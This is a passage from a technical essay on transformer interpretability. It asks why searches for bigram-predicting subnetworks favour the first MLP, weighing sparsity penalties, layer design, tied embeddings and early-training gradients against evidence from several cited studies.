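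Frozen random layers store arbitrary facts poorly. Zhong and Andreas trained transformers to memorise a table that assigned a random number to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. A fully trained transformer memorised 80.5% of the table, but one with random layers and trained embeddings memorised only 4.5%. Much of a bigram table is arbitrary in the same way, since no rule predicts that "Obama" follows "Barack". A model can store such facts only in numbers that training or the search has adjusted. In Chang and Bergen's search on random layers, those numbers are the mask scores and, where they used trained embeddings, the embeddings.

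### Two searches with different penalties

The correlations in the table come from searches with $\lambda = 0$, which usually kept about half of the weights. A mask that large can't be very concentrated in one layer. If a mask over Pythia 1B kept half of all weights, including every weight in the first MLP, that MLP would make up only 8.3% of the subnetwork.

The finding about location comes from sparse masks. Chang and Bergen used $\lambda = 100$ for these masks in Pythia 1B and $\lambda = 10$ in the two smaller models. They report that, for a given number of weights, bigram correlations are lower at step zero than later in training. But both the embeddings and the layers are random at step zero, so the later improvement could come from either.

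A sparse search on random layers with trained embeddings would separate the layers' contribution from the embeddings', but Chang and Bergen don't report one. The trained Pythia 1B needs 1.4 million weights to reach a correlation of 0.959. If random layers needed many more weights to match that, the difference would measure what the trained layers had learned, but a similar number would leave little reason to think that training had stored bigram statistics in the layers.

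### Why a penalty favours layers with large gradients

The loss used in the search may explain why sparse masks concentrate in one place. Chang and Bergen don't derive the explanation below, but it follows from their formula.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the masked weight $M_i w_i$. The derivative of the loss implies that gradient descent raises the weight's score only when:

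$$-w_i g_i > \frac{\lambda}{|M|}$$

The left side of this inequality is the weight's benefit, measured as the rate at which the cross-entropy falls as the mask value rises. The right side is the weight's penalty, which in Pythia 1B is 100 divided by 805,306,368, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. The penalty is about the same in Pythia 160M, where both $\lambda$ and the number of weights are roughly a tenth as large.

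The penalty on a weight is the same in every layer, but the benefit of increasing it depends on its gradient. Suppose two weights in Pythia 1B both equal 0.02, and increasing either one would improve the bigram predictions. The gradients in this example are invented.

| | Weight in an early layer | Weight in a later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient $g$ | $-2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $-2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
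| Benefit $-wg$ | $4.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $0.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Price | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Direction of the score | up | down |

The search starts to remove the second weight even though it is useful. If gradients are generally larger in early layers, more weights there will have gradients large enough to offset the sparsity penalty, so the sparse mask will contain more of them.

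This effect should be easiest to see at step zero, because random weights are usually about the same size in every layer. In a trained model, some layers may have larger weights than others, which also changes the benefit. Zhong and Andreas, following the GPT-2 recipe, drew the MLP weights in every layer from the same distribution. With a scheme like that, the first MLP's weights are no larger than the others', so any advantage it has must come from the gradients.

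An early advantage may also last. Every score starts at 0, and NeuroSurgeon, the toolkit that Chang and Bergen adapted, keeps the weights whose final scores are positive and drops those whose scores are negative. Savarese and colleagues point out that the gradients of the scores vanish as the sigmoid sharpens, so a score has less and less chance to change sign. The weights whose scores have already risen also reduce the cross-entropy, so the others can reduce it less for the same penalty.

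### Whether the optimiser would cancel the effect

Many optimisers rescale gradients before using them. Adam, which is also common in ordinary training, divides each parameter's step by a running average of its gradients' size. Two scores with gradients of very different sizes then move at similar speeds, so one might expect gradient size to stop mattering.

They still matter when there is a penalty. Adam divides a score's total gradient, which already combines the benefit and the penalty, by a positive number, and this division can't change the gradient's sign. In the example above, Adam would move the two scores at about the same speed, but still move the first one up and the second one down.

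Without a penalty, a score rises whenever turning up its weight would help at all. In a random network, that should be true of about half of the weights in any layer, however large the gradients are. This fits Chang and Bergen's observation that searches with $\lambda = 0$ keep about half of the weights. If this explanation is right, the concentration in the first MLP under Adam should be weak without a penalty and become stronger as $\lambda$ increases.

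Chang and Bergen give their learning rate (0.00005) but not their optimiser. The toolkit description in Lepori, Pavlick and Serre's *NeuroSurgeon* (2023) doesn't name one either. Savarese and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum in their image experiments, and other researchers have since trained mask scores with Adam.

Chang and Bergen probably used Adam or a similar optimiser, since their searches usually finished in 5,000 to 10,000 steps. For a score in Pythia 1B that only the penalty affects, with $\lambda = 100$ and their learning rate, plain gradient descent would need more than 10,000 steps to bring the mask value below 0.1, whereas Adam would need fewer than 3,000. The argument about the penalty holds with either optimiser.

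### Experiments that could identify the cause

The formula shows that a sparse mask would favor weights with large gradients, but not that the first MLP has such weights. Chang and Bergen could check this with a few backward passes at the start of a search, by calculating $-w_i g_i$ for every weight and counting how many values in each layer exceed the per-weight penalty. If the first MLP had no more of these than other MLPs, the penalty could not explain the concentration, at least at the start. They would have to use the search's own loss and half-strength weights, because gradients from ordinary training could be distributed differently across layers.

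If the first MLP does have larger gradients, there could be two reasons. Early layers might receive larger gradients whatever the model has to predict, or the first MLP might receive them for bigram prediction in particular, because the current token is easiest to read there. In the second case, the gradients would be large because the weights are useful for bigram prediction, so gradient size would not be a separate explanation.

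One way to remove the effect of gradient size is to balance the penalty by layer. When Zhou and colleagues chose their masks, they ranked weights only against others in the same layer and fixed in advance the share of each layer to keep. A search for bigram prediction could use this approach to keep the same number of weights in every MLP. Researchers could then keep one MLP at a time and compare the correlations. If the first MLP still gave the best bigram predictions, it would be better suited to the task and not just easier for the search to use.

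Another option is to make the masks sparse without a penalty. Savarese and colleagues found that the starting value of the scores strongly affected how many weights survived, while changing $\lambda$ within the range they tested made little difference. If every score started slightly below 0, a weight would survive only if the search kept pushing its score upwards. Under Adam, the consistency of those pushes would matter more than their size.

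A search with a different target could test whether the current token matters. For example, the target could be the overall frequency of each token, which is the same at every position, so a model can predict it without knowing the current token. If most of the weights in the sparse mask still came from the first MLP, easy access to the current token could not be the reason.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a small demonstration by Lepori and colleagues, who trained a two-layer transformer on both addition and multiplication and searched for a sparse subnetwork for each task. The two subnetworks overlapped almost completely in the first MLP but very little in the second. This could mean that the search tends to select certain weights in the first MLP whatever the task. But both tasks require the model to read numbers, so the first MLP may do processing that both need.

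## What the first MLP can see, and what it is found to do

The first MLP receives the current token's embedding before the model has mixed much context into it. This alone might explain why bigram weights collect there, regardless of gradient size. How much context the input contains depends on the layer's design, and Chang and Bergen searched models of two different designs.

### One row per token

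Pythia models run attention and the MLP side by side instead of one after the other. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an earlier open model with the same design, gives the update as a single sum:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(x))$$

In Pythia, the attention and MLP sublayers read the same $x$, so the first MLP reads the stream before attention has added anything to it. It also receives no position information, because Pythia uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which only rotate the queries and keys inside attention by an angle that depends on position. The first MLP's input is therefore the normalised embedding of the current token, and its output for "fish" is the same vector in every sentence and at every position.

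A function with about 50,000 possible inputs can be written as a lookup table with about 50,000 rows. In Pythia 1B each row has 2,048 numbers, so the table has roughly 100 million entries, which the first MLP computes from 33.6 million weights. No other MLP in the model can be written as a table of this kind. The second MLP also takes the output of the first attention sublayer as input, so even with only one earlier token it has 2.5 billion possible inputs.

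Graef (2024), in *Transformer tricks*, proposes using this to make models faster by computing much of the first layer once for every vocabulary entry and storing the results. In a parallel model with RoPE, the stored row can include the MLP's output. In a sequential model with RoPE, the MLP's input includes attention's output, so the row can hold only what is computed before attention combines positions. The method doesn't work if the model adds a position vector to the embedding, because the same token has a different input at each position. The savings are at most 25% for a model with four layers and 3% for one with 32, since only the first layer can be precomputed this way.

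The table also limits how the first MLP can directly affect Pythia's predictions. Its direct contribution to the final scores depends only on the current token, apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation, so it can only be a bigram prediction. But the MLP could also store facts that don't predict the next token on their own, such as that "fish" can be a noun or a verb, which later layers could combine with context.

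It is less obvious why the model needs this second table. The embedding matrix already has a row for each token, the same length as the token's row in the MLP's table, and training can set every entry freely. Later layers read the sum of the two rows, so training could in principle have stored that sum in the embedding matrix. One possible reason is that all tokens share the MLP's weights. In a model with separate input and output matrices, a rare token's embedding row gets a gradient from the loss only when the token appears in the input, whereas every token in the training text helps adjust the MLP. The model could then apply what it learns about common surnames to a rare one.

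### When attention runs first

GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral all run attention before the MLP. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, while Llama 2 and Mistral use RoPE.

| | Pythia | Llama 2, Mistral | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of sublayers | side by side | attention, then MLP | attention, then MLP |
| Where positions enter | inside attention | inside attention | added to the embedding |
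| What the first MLP reads | token | token and first attention output | token, position and first attention output |

The first attention sublayer of GPT-2 small brings in context. Of its 12 heads, six spread their attention over roughly the previous 50 tokens, three concentrate on the last five, and two attend to earlier copies of the current token. Some neurons in the first MLP use the broad average from the first six heads to detect a particular kind of text, such as religious or British writing.

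Other neurons seem to join neighbouring tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, estimated how much each input token contributes to each position's vector before and after an MLP. An MLP can strengthen or weaken the contributions that attention has brought in from other positions. In GPT-2, the MLPs of the early layers changed these contributions most. The token pairs that the first MLP strengthened most included "stud" with "ies" and "begin" with "ning", each of which forms a single word.

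In other sequential models, the first MLP seems to receive little that matters from earlier tokens. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split English words that a model stores as one token into two pieces, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They measured how closely the model's vector at the second piece, near the end of the network, resembled its vector for the intact word. Some splits worked well and others didn't. For example, "po" plus "or" scored 0.91 for "poor", while "err" plus "or" scored 0.48 for "error". They ran the model on pairs like this, which share a second piece, and copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one.

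In Llama 2 7B, copying anything from the first layer at the second piece made no difference, but copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. So although the first attention sublayer runs before the first MLP, it had not yet moved information about the first piece to the second piece's position, at least not in a way that affected the result. The first MLP was in practice working with the current token at that position, as it does in Pythia.

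Busigin and Pinter found that, in all twelve models they tested, attention carried the signal and MLPs combined it with the local token. This took one to five layers in the RoPE models. It took five to ten in models with learned positions, like GPT-2's, so their first MLPs would also receive only part of the information from neighbouring tokens. They suspect that attention can find the previous token more easily when it has direct access to relative positions, but they have not tested this.

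Cutting the first MLP off from attention also does little harm to performance. GPT-NeoX-20B uses the parallel design for speed. In an earlier codebase, that design raised throughput by 15% with comparable loss early in training. *First Attentions Last* bypasses the link from attention to the MLP inside each layer and substitutes the first layer's attention output.

Chang and Bergen found that bigram weights are concentrated in the first MLP in both Pythia and GPT-2, so the concentration does not require a context-free input. If access to such an input were the main cause, we would still expect a stronger concentration in Pythia. Chang and Bergen describe the patterns as similar across models but do not compare their strength. That comparison would be hard to interpret because the two families also differ in their position encodings, training data and embeddings. A better test would train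 two copies of one model that differ only in whether attention and the MLP run in parallel.

### How much context gets in the way

Later MLPs can also read the current token, since its embedding stays in the stream, but less easily. Suppose the embedding has length 1, and by some later layer the sublayers have added vectors whose sum has length 3 and is at right angles to it. The stream then has length 3.16. After normalisation, the embedding's part is about a third of what it was in the first layer, so a neuron needs input weights about three times as large to respond as strongly to the token.

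The added vectors also create a little noise. In a stream with 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length 3 typically contributes only about 0.07 along any single direction, compared with 1 for the token itself. A later MLP therefore gets a weaker token signal but can still separate it from the context. Real context vectors are not random, so they could interfere more.

A later MLP's disadvantage may disappear by the end of the mask search. If a sparse mask switches off every sublayer before the tenth MLP, the residual stream there still holds the original embedding, apart from any constant bias terms. The tenth MLP then has the same access to the token as the first, so the finished subnetwork could be there instead.

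At step zero, if the weights of every MLP in a Pre-LN model are drawn from the same distribution and all the other sublayers are off, no MLP is better at bigram prediction than another, except by luck. The search's preference for the first MLP must therefore arise while other layers are still active, as they are at the start of the search, when every weight is at half strength. At that stage the first MLP has the cleanest input. It also has the most layers after it, which can process its output further and may affect its gradients. The result at step zero doesn't show which of these differences matters.

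### Why the direct path is not enough

Bigram statistics could also go in the direct path from embedding to unembedding that Elhage and colleagues described. In GPT-2, though, this path has a serious limitation because the model uses tied embeddings, meaning that the unembedding matrix is the transpose of the embedding matrix, $W_U = W_E^{\top}$.

If $e_a$ is the embedding of token $a$, and the final normalisation is left out, the direct path gives token $b$ after token $a$ the score

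$$s(a,b) = e_a \cdot e_b = e_b \cdot e_a = s(b,a)$$

The path gives "the" after "of" the same score as "of" after "the", although "of the" is one of the most common pairs in English and "the of" hardly ever occurs. It also favours repetition, because the score of a token after itself is the squared length of its embedding, and no other token with an embedding of the same length can score higher.

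The rest of the output step helps only a little. The vector $\beta$ in the final normalisation adds a fixed amount $v_b$ to the score of each next token, and the softmax divides by a total $Z_a$ that depends on the current one. If the normalisation otherwise acts as a fixed scale, then:

$$\log P(b \mid a) = s(a,b) + v_b - \log Z_a$$

Subtracting the same expression for the reverse order removes $s$, because it is symmetric:

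$$\log P(b \mid a) - \log P(a \mid b) = t_b - t_a, \qquad t_x = v_x + \log Z_x$$

So each token has a single number $t$, and the more probable order of two tokens always runs from the lower number to the higher. This scheme can represent "of the", if "the" has a higher number than "of", but it can't represent the toy corpus from earlier. In that corpus, "fish" follows "the", "ate" follows "fish" and "the" follows "ate", and none of these pairs occurs in reverse. "Fish" would need a higher number than "the", "ate" a higher number than "fish", and "the" a higher number than "ate", which can't all be true.

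Some sublayer has to break this symmetry, and an MLP can do it easily. If $m(e_a)$ is the vector that the MLP adds for token $a$, the score becomes $(e_a + m(e_a)) \cdot e_b$, and $m(e_a) \cdot e_b$ need not equal $m(e_b) \cdot e_a$. Researchers who work on GPT-2 small often describe its first MLP as an extended embedding for this reason. Later layers mostly use the first MLP's output and rely less on the raw embedding. The sharp turn that Chang and Bergen measured in the first layer fits this description.

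Tied embeddings explain why GPT-2's layers must contribute to bigram predictions, but not why the first MLP in particular does so. A later MLP could also break the symmetry, as could an attention head that attends to its own position. Tying can't be the general reason either. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so its direct path can give "of the" and "the of" different scores, yet with all layers switched off, the two Pythia models came no closer to bigram predictions than the retrained GPT-2 small.

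### Joining word pieces, and removing layers

If the first MLP extends the embedding, later layers should depend on it heavily. Much of the evidence on this comes from research on detokenisation, in which a model combines the pieces of a word or name into one representation. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that all language models go through four stages, starting with detokenisation. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found signs of it in GPT-2's first attention sublayer by examining the weights without running the model.

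Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Changes to the early and final layers did much more damage than changes to the middle layers.

These experiments removed attention and the MLP together, but Busigin and Pinter set only the MLP's output to zero, at the second piece of each split word in Llama 2 7B. Removing the second layer's MLP lowered the similarity to the intact word from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any layer, and removing the first layer's MLP had a similar effect. Removing any MLP after the fourth layer left the similarity above 0.93.

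The first MLP could not have combined the two pieces, because information about the earlier piece had not yet reached it. It was presumably preparing the second piece's vector for the next layer to use. In that role it acts as an extended embedding, but this is not evidence about whether it helps predict the next token. Some of the damage could also come from losing a constant output, as in Chang and Bergen's ablation.

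### Giving every MLP the same input

To find out whether access explains the importance of early MLPs, one would want a model in which every MLP has equal access to the current token. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, built one at Apple for other reasons, mainly to make MLPs easier to interpret and to store outside the graphics card. In their design, every MLP reads the original token embedding $x^{0}$ and nothing else:

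$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x^{l-1}) + \text{MLP}_l(\text{LN}_l(x^{0}))$$

In MemoryLLM, only attention handles context, so every MLP is a lookup table, as the first one is in Pythia. This restriction hurts performance less than one might expect. A model of this kind with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so lower is better.

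Jaiswal and colleagues then removed one MLP at a time. In the ordinary model, the first and last MLPs mattered most. In MemoryLLM, the MLPs' contribution fell notably after the first few layers and did not rise again at the end, even though every MLP had equal access to the token embeddings.

This is hard to explain only by what the first MLP can read. MemoryLLM's last MLP reads the same input as the first, and its output goes almost directly to the unembedding, so it should be well placed to make bigram predictions. An early MLP's output may be useful to more of the model. In a 24-layer model, 23 attention sublayers can read the first MLP's output, while only the unembedding reads the last MLP's. Larger gradients in early layers could have a similar effect.

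The experiment measures how much each MLP matters for the loss, not how much bigram information it holds. Running the mask search on a MemoryLLM model would be more informative. If the bigram weights were still mostly in the first MLP, its special access in ordinary models could not be the main reason they are concentrated there.

### Lookup tables for short sequences

DeepSeek has studied the same question by giving a model ready-made tables and observing what its early layers do differently. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers waste their early layers rebuilding what is really a static table. Their module, Engram, looks up the last two or three tokens in large tables of learned vectors. It multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1, which depends on how well the stored vector matches the current stream, and adds it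 to the stream.

Cheng and colleagues compared two 27-billion-parameter models, one with Engram and one without, that used the same computation per token and the same training data. Engram's tables lowered the validation loss from 1.634 to 1.622. The vectors after layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those after about layer 12 of the other model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tables relieve the early layers of "static reconstruction" and in effect make the network deeper. This result is what we would expect if early layers normally use much of their capacity for short, fixed sequences, although similar vectors don't prove that two layers do the same job.

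Cheng and colleagues tried a single Engram module at each depth of a smaller, 12-layer model. The loss was 1.808 without the module and fell to 1.770 with it at the start of layer 2, the best position. They attribute the weaker result in layer 1 to the gate, which needs at least one round of attention to measure how well a stored vector fits the context.

Engram supports the view that lookup belongs early in the network, but it does not test the first MLP directly. Its shortest key combines the previous and current tokens, so it has no table for the current token alone. The embedding and the first layer still have to provide that lookup. When Engram is used at only one position, it works best after the whole first layer.

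More recent measurements show which statistics such tables take over. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram tables in layers 2 and 15, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar one in layer 2. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, found that removing the tables from the DeepSeek model lowered its score on PopQA, a test of facts about obscure people and works, from 52.4 to 15.6. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and at least 0.20 at each piece of "Pianoplayers".

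Table lookups for common sequences were frequent but contributed little. Chen and colleagues counted how often each table row came up in a sample of text and estimated how much each lookup contributes to the model's residual stream. In layer 2, rows for token pairs that came up more than 1,000 times accounted for 32% of the pair lookups on PopQA questions but only 3.8% of the contribution. The rest of the network presumably handles frequent pairs well enough without the tables. The statistics of these pairs also matter most for a bigram table, because the pairs occur at so many positions.

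### Token detectors in later layers

Other evidence suggests that bigram information is spread more widely. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They looked for token detectors, which are MLP neurons that respond to one to five particular tokens. A neuron counted only if it was active at least 95% of the time when its tokens appeared and those tokens caused at least 95% of its activations.

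Many of these neurons in effect make bigram predictions. One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model responds to "weather" in its various spellings and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", so it stores part of a row of a bigram table. The largest model has 5,351 detectors, spread across multiple layers. Each layer covers at most about 1,500 tokens, mostly ones that earlier layers don't, and together the layers cover more than 10,000.

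In OPT models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the number of detectors rises with depth and then falls. The models Chang and Bergen searched are in this size range, so the two studies seem to disagree. Chang and Bergen note that the shift towards next-token predictions comes much earlier in their results. They describe Voita and colleagues as finding such neurons across all layers, but the counts of token detectors cover only the first half of each network.

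A neuron in the tenth layer can respond reliably to "school" only if the current token is still easy to read there. The detectors in later layers therefore show that, for thousands of tokens, MLPs there can still read the current token after context has been mixed in. The first MLP's clean input makes these tokens easier to detect, but it isn't necessary.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the two methods count different things. Fewer than 1 in 200 neurons in the first half of the largest model qualify as strict detectors. The first MLP could store most of its bigram information in neurons that each respond to hundreds of tokens, which would show up in a mask but not count as detectors. Chang and Bergen also found only a plurality of the bigram weights in the first MLP, so other layers contain some of them too. They did not search any OPT models, so nobody knows how the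 two methods would compare on the same network.

Voita and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the detectors lower the scores of the tokens they detect. For example, the "weather" neuron makes another "weather" less likely. They interpret this as a mechanism for clearing out the current token to make room for the next one. A more specific reason may be that tied embeddings, which OPT also uses, make the direct path give the current token a high score as its own successor, and something has to cancel that score.

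### Pairs, and sequences without a fixed bigram table

A first MLP that receives the previous token through attention can store statistics about pairs of tokens. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences in which each token was one of ten states. Each sequence came from one of a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Every chain had its own transition probabilities, so the model had to infer from the sequence which probabilities applied.

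When there were few enough chains to memorise, each sublayer learned a distinct step. The first attention sublayer copied the previous state to the current position, and the first MLP turned the two states into a vector for the pair. The second attention sublayer averaged these vectors over the sequence to identify the chain, and the second MLP combined the average with the current state to predict the next one. The pair vectors had to come from a nonlinear step, because if each were just the sum of a vector for the previous state and a vector for the current one, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred, not on which states followed which.

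Earlier in training, attention in the same networks spread evenly over the whole sequence, and the first MLP converted the resulting state frequencies directly into a prediction. The prediction hardly depended on the current state, even though the first MLP had full access to it.

The reason is probably the data. Gibson and colleagues drew each chain's transition table at random, so with many chains, the current state alone is almost no help in predicting the next one, and a fixed bigram table would barely lower the loss. In ordinary text, by contrast, "of the" is common in nearly every document. Easy access to the current token allows the first MLP to store bigram statistics, but it learns to do so only if they help lower the training loss.

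## What next-token loss teaches first

A model that predicts the next token from only the current one can do no better than the bigram table. The gradient at the start of training, which we can calculate by hand, determines whether a model learns this table first. The limit alone doesn't determine the order, since training could reach the same point by many routes.

### The best prediction from one token

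Suppose a model gives token $b$ the probability $q(b \mid a)$ whenever the current token is $a$, whatever came before. If $P(a)$ is the share of positions where $a$ is the current token, the expected loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\sum_a P(a)\sum_b P(b \mid a)\log q(b \mid a) = H + \sum_a P(a)\,\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

$H$ is the loss of the bigram table and does not depend on $q$. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\frac{P(b \mid a)}{q(b \mid a)}$ over the tokens that follow $a$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The bigram table therefore has a lower loss than any other function of the current token.

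In the earlier toy corpus, $H$ is 0.32 and an even spread has a loss of 1.39. The difference, 1.07, is the even spread's average divergence from the bigram table.

### The first gradient step

Let $s(a,b)$ be the score that the model gives $b$ after $a$, and suppose for now that training can adjust each of these scores separately. For a single prediction, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token actually came next. Averaging over the text gives:

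$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s(a,b)} = P(a)\big[q(b \mid a) - P(b \mid a)\big]$$

An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary, so $q(b \mid a)$ is close to $1/V$:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s(a,b)} = P(a)\left[\frac{1}{V} - P(b \mid a)\right] = -\bar{B}_{ab}$$

$\bar{B}$ is the centred bigram table. Each of its rows sums to zero, and rows for common tokens have larger entries. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes every score by $\eta\bar{B}_{ab}$. For the toy corpus, $\bar{B}$ is:

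| Current token | the | fish | ate | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.077 | 0.231 | −0.077 | −0.077 |
| fish | −0.077 | −0.077 | 0.154 | 0 |
| ate | 0.019 | −0.058 | −0.058 | 0.096 |
| . | 0.115 | −0.038 | −0.038 | −0.038 |

With a learning rate of 1, this step raises the probability of "ate" after "fish" from 0.25 to 0.29 and lowers the loss from 1.39 to 1.25. The score of a full stop after "fish" doesn't change, because its true probability equals the uniform guess of 0.25.

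"The" and the full stop each have only one possible successor in this corpus, but the entry for "the" (0.231) is twice the entry for the full stop (0.115) because "the" is the current token twice as often, which doubles the factor $P(a)$. In real text some tokens are thousands of times as common as others, so a model should learn what follows "of" long before it learns what follows a rare surname.

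The gradient on these scores disappears once the model's average prediction after each token equals that token's row of the bigram table. After that, further learning happens only in the parts of the model that use context. A model that uses context can also match the table. If it predicts "ate" with certainty after three of the four occurrences of "fish" and a full stop after the fourth, its average prediction after "fish" is still 0.75 for "ate" and 0.25 for a full stop.

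Chang and Bergen trained their masks to match the whole distribution $P(\cdot \mid a)$ rather than the token that actually came next. For scores that depend only on the current token, the mask search still has the same gradient as ordinary training when averaged over the text.

### The same error reaches every layer

A real model computes its scores from the residual stream instead of storing a separate score for each pair of tokens, so training must correct errors in the scores by changing shared weights. At position $i$, the error is $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y_i$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. If we ignore the final normalisation, the corresponding error in the residual stream is $(p_i - y_i)W_U^{\top}$.

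The stream is a sum of sublayer outputs, so this same vector reaches every sublayer. Each sublayer also receives extra terms that pass back through the layers above it. Ignoring those for a moment, and writing $h_i$ for the hidden activations of an MLP, the gradient for the MLP's output matrix is:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{\text{out}}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^{\top}(p_i - y_i)\,W_U^{\top}$$

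If the activations depend only on the current token, as in the first layer of Pythia, all positions with the same token can be grouped together. At an even start this gives:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{\text{out}}} \approx -\sum_a h(a)^{\top}\,\bar{B}_a\,W_U^{\top}$$

Here $\bar{B}_a$ is the row of the centred table for token $a$. The expression has no term for depth, so the loss explains what a model learns first but not which layer learns it. A later MLP's activations also vary with context, but its first gradient still contains the bigram table as long as those activations carry some information about the current token. The layers can differ in how clearly their activations identify the token and in the size of the extra terms from the layers above.

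The expression also suggests why a model might learn overall token frequencies even before bigrams. After one step, the MLP's output for a token $c$ has changed by:

$$\eta\sum_a \big(h(c)\cdot h(a)\big)\,\bar{B}_a\,W_U^{\top}$$

Each token therefore gets a mixture of every token's row, weighted by how much their activations overlap. ReLU activations are never negative, so even unrelated tokens overlap. In a wide layer with random weights, the overlap between two unrelated tokens is about 0.32 of a token's overlap with itself. Most tokens make up a tiny fraction of the text, so the other rows swamp a token's own. Added together, the rows give:

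$$\sum_a \bar{B}_{ab} = P(b) - \frac{1}{V}$$

This is how much more common $b$ is than the average token. The MLP therefore first learns to raise the scores of common tokens everywhere, and later learns to separate the individual rows.

### A proof for attention-only models

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this result for transformers with attention but no MLPs, trained on natural text with all layers learning at once. The residual stream has one dimension for each vocabulary token, so the output matrix $W_O$, which serves as the unembedding, has a separate entry for every pair of tokens.

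They start from very small random weights and take $s$ steps of gradient descent on the full dataset. The output matrix is then close to $s\eta$ times the centred bigram table:

$$\lVert W_O - s\eta\bar{B}\rVert_F \le 3s^2\eta^2$$

The Frobenius norm on the left is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the value matrix of layer $l$, which in this model does the work of both $W_V$ and $W_O$ in an ordinary attention head, the result is:

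$$\left\lVert V^{(l)} - \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar{\Phi}^{\top}\bar{B}^{\top}\right\rVert_F \le 12s^3\eta^3$$

$\bar{\Phi}$ is a table of which tokens tend to appear anywhere before a given token in a text. In the TinyStories corpus of simple children's stories, for example, it links "fish" with "pond" and "lake".

In the proof, the value matrices lag behind the output matrix because the error must pass back through it to reach them. If all weights start at exactly zero, no error can pass through the output matrix in the first step, so only that matrix changes, and it becomes $\eta\bar{B}$. In the second step, the error passes through it and the value matrices change too. The weights that set the attention pattern don't change until the third step, and they grow with the fourth power of the learning rate. When $s\eta$ is 0.02 and $s$ is large, the leading factors are about 0.02 for the output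 matrix, 0.0002 for the value matrices and 0.00000002 for the attention-pattern weights.

The formula for the value matrices is the same in every layer, though it should differ in the first if next-token loss alone favoured that layer. The theorem puts the bigram table in the output matrix, outside the layers. Real models can't copy this arrangement exactly. The unembedding of Pythia 1B, for example, has 2,048 numbers per token rather than one for each of about 50,000 possible predecessors, so training has to build the table from the embedding, the layers and the unembedding together.

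The proof covers only the start of training. For a three-layer model and sequences of 200 tokens, it requires $s\eta$ to stay below about 0.028, which allows five steps at a learning rate of 0.005. Im and colleagues tested how long the formulas remain accurate by training such a model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. The cosine similarity between the learned and predicted matrices stayed at or above 0.998 through 100 passes over the data, or about 3,200 steps. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

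They also removed the predicted component from one trained matrix at a time.

| Matrix changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Attention pattern, first / second / third layer | 5.350 / 5.352 / 5.361 |
| Value, first / second / third layer | 6.192 / 6.526 / 6.520 |
| Output | 8.287 |

Removing the bigram component from the output matrix raises the model's loss above 8.01, the loss from guessing evenly over 3,000 words. Of the value matrices, the first layer's matters least.

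### The first MLP in Pythia-1.4B

When MLPs are added, the layers differ again. Im and colleagues fed the vocabulary of Pythia-1.4B into the model one token at a time and recorded the vector after each layer. They measured which tokens had related vectors and compared the result with the pattern that their formula for the value matrices predicts from web text. Early in training, the two matched closely at every layer. As training continued, the match weakened, starting with the earlier layers.

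Im and colleagues left each layer's MLP output out of that layer's vector and found that the relations between tokens changed noticeably only at the first layer. They suggest that the first MLP creates these relations and that later layers preserve them. This evidence is useful because it points to the first MLP without relying on a mask search, which could itself be biased towards that layer.

It is weaker evidence about storage. Leaving out the tenth MLP doesn't remove the first MLP's output, which is already in the stream the tenth layer receives. A later MLP could hold a good deal of information and still change the overall pattern very little, because the pattern is already there. The pattern also combines bigrams with longer-range associations, so matching it doesn't directly measure bigram prediction.

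### Why feed-forward layers learn these associations before attention

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied models with both kinds of sublayer. They designed a task in which a guess from the current token competes with an answer from context. Each sequence has 256 characters and mostly follows the character statistics of Shakespeare. One character is the trigger. For each sequence, they pick a target character at random, then follow every trigger with either the target or a fixed noise token, with equal probability. The sequence ends with a trigger, and the model must predict the next token.

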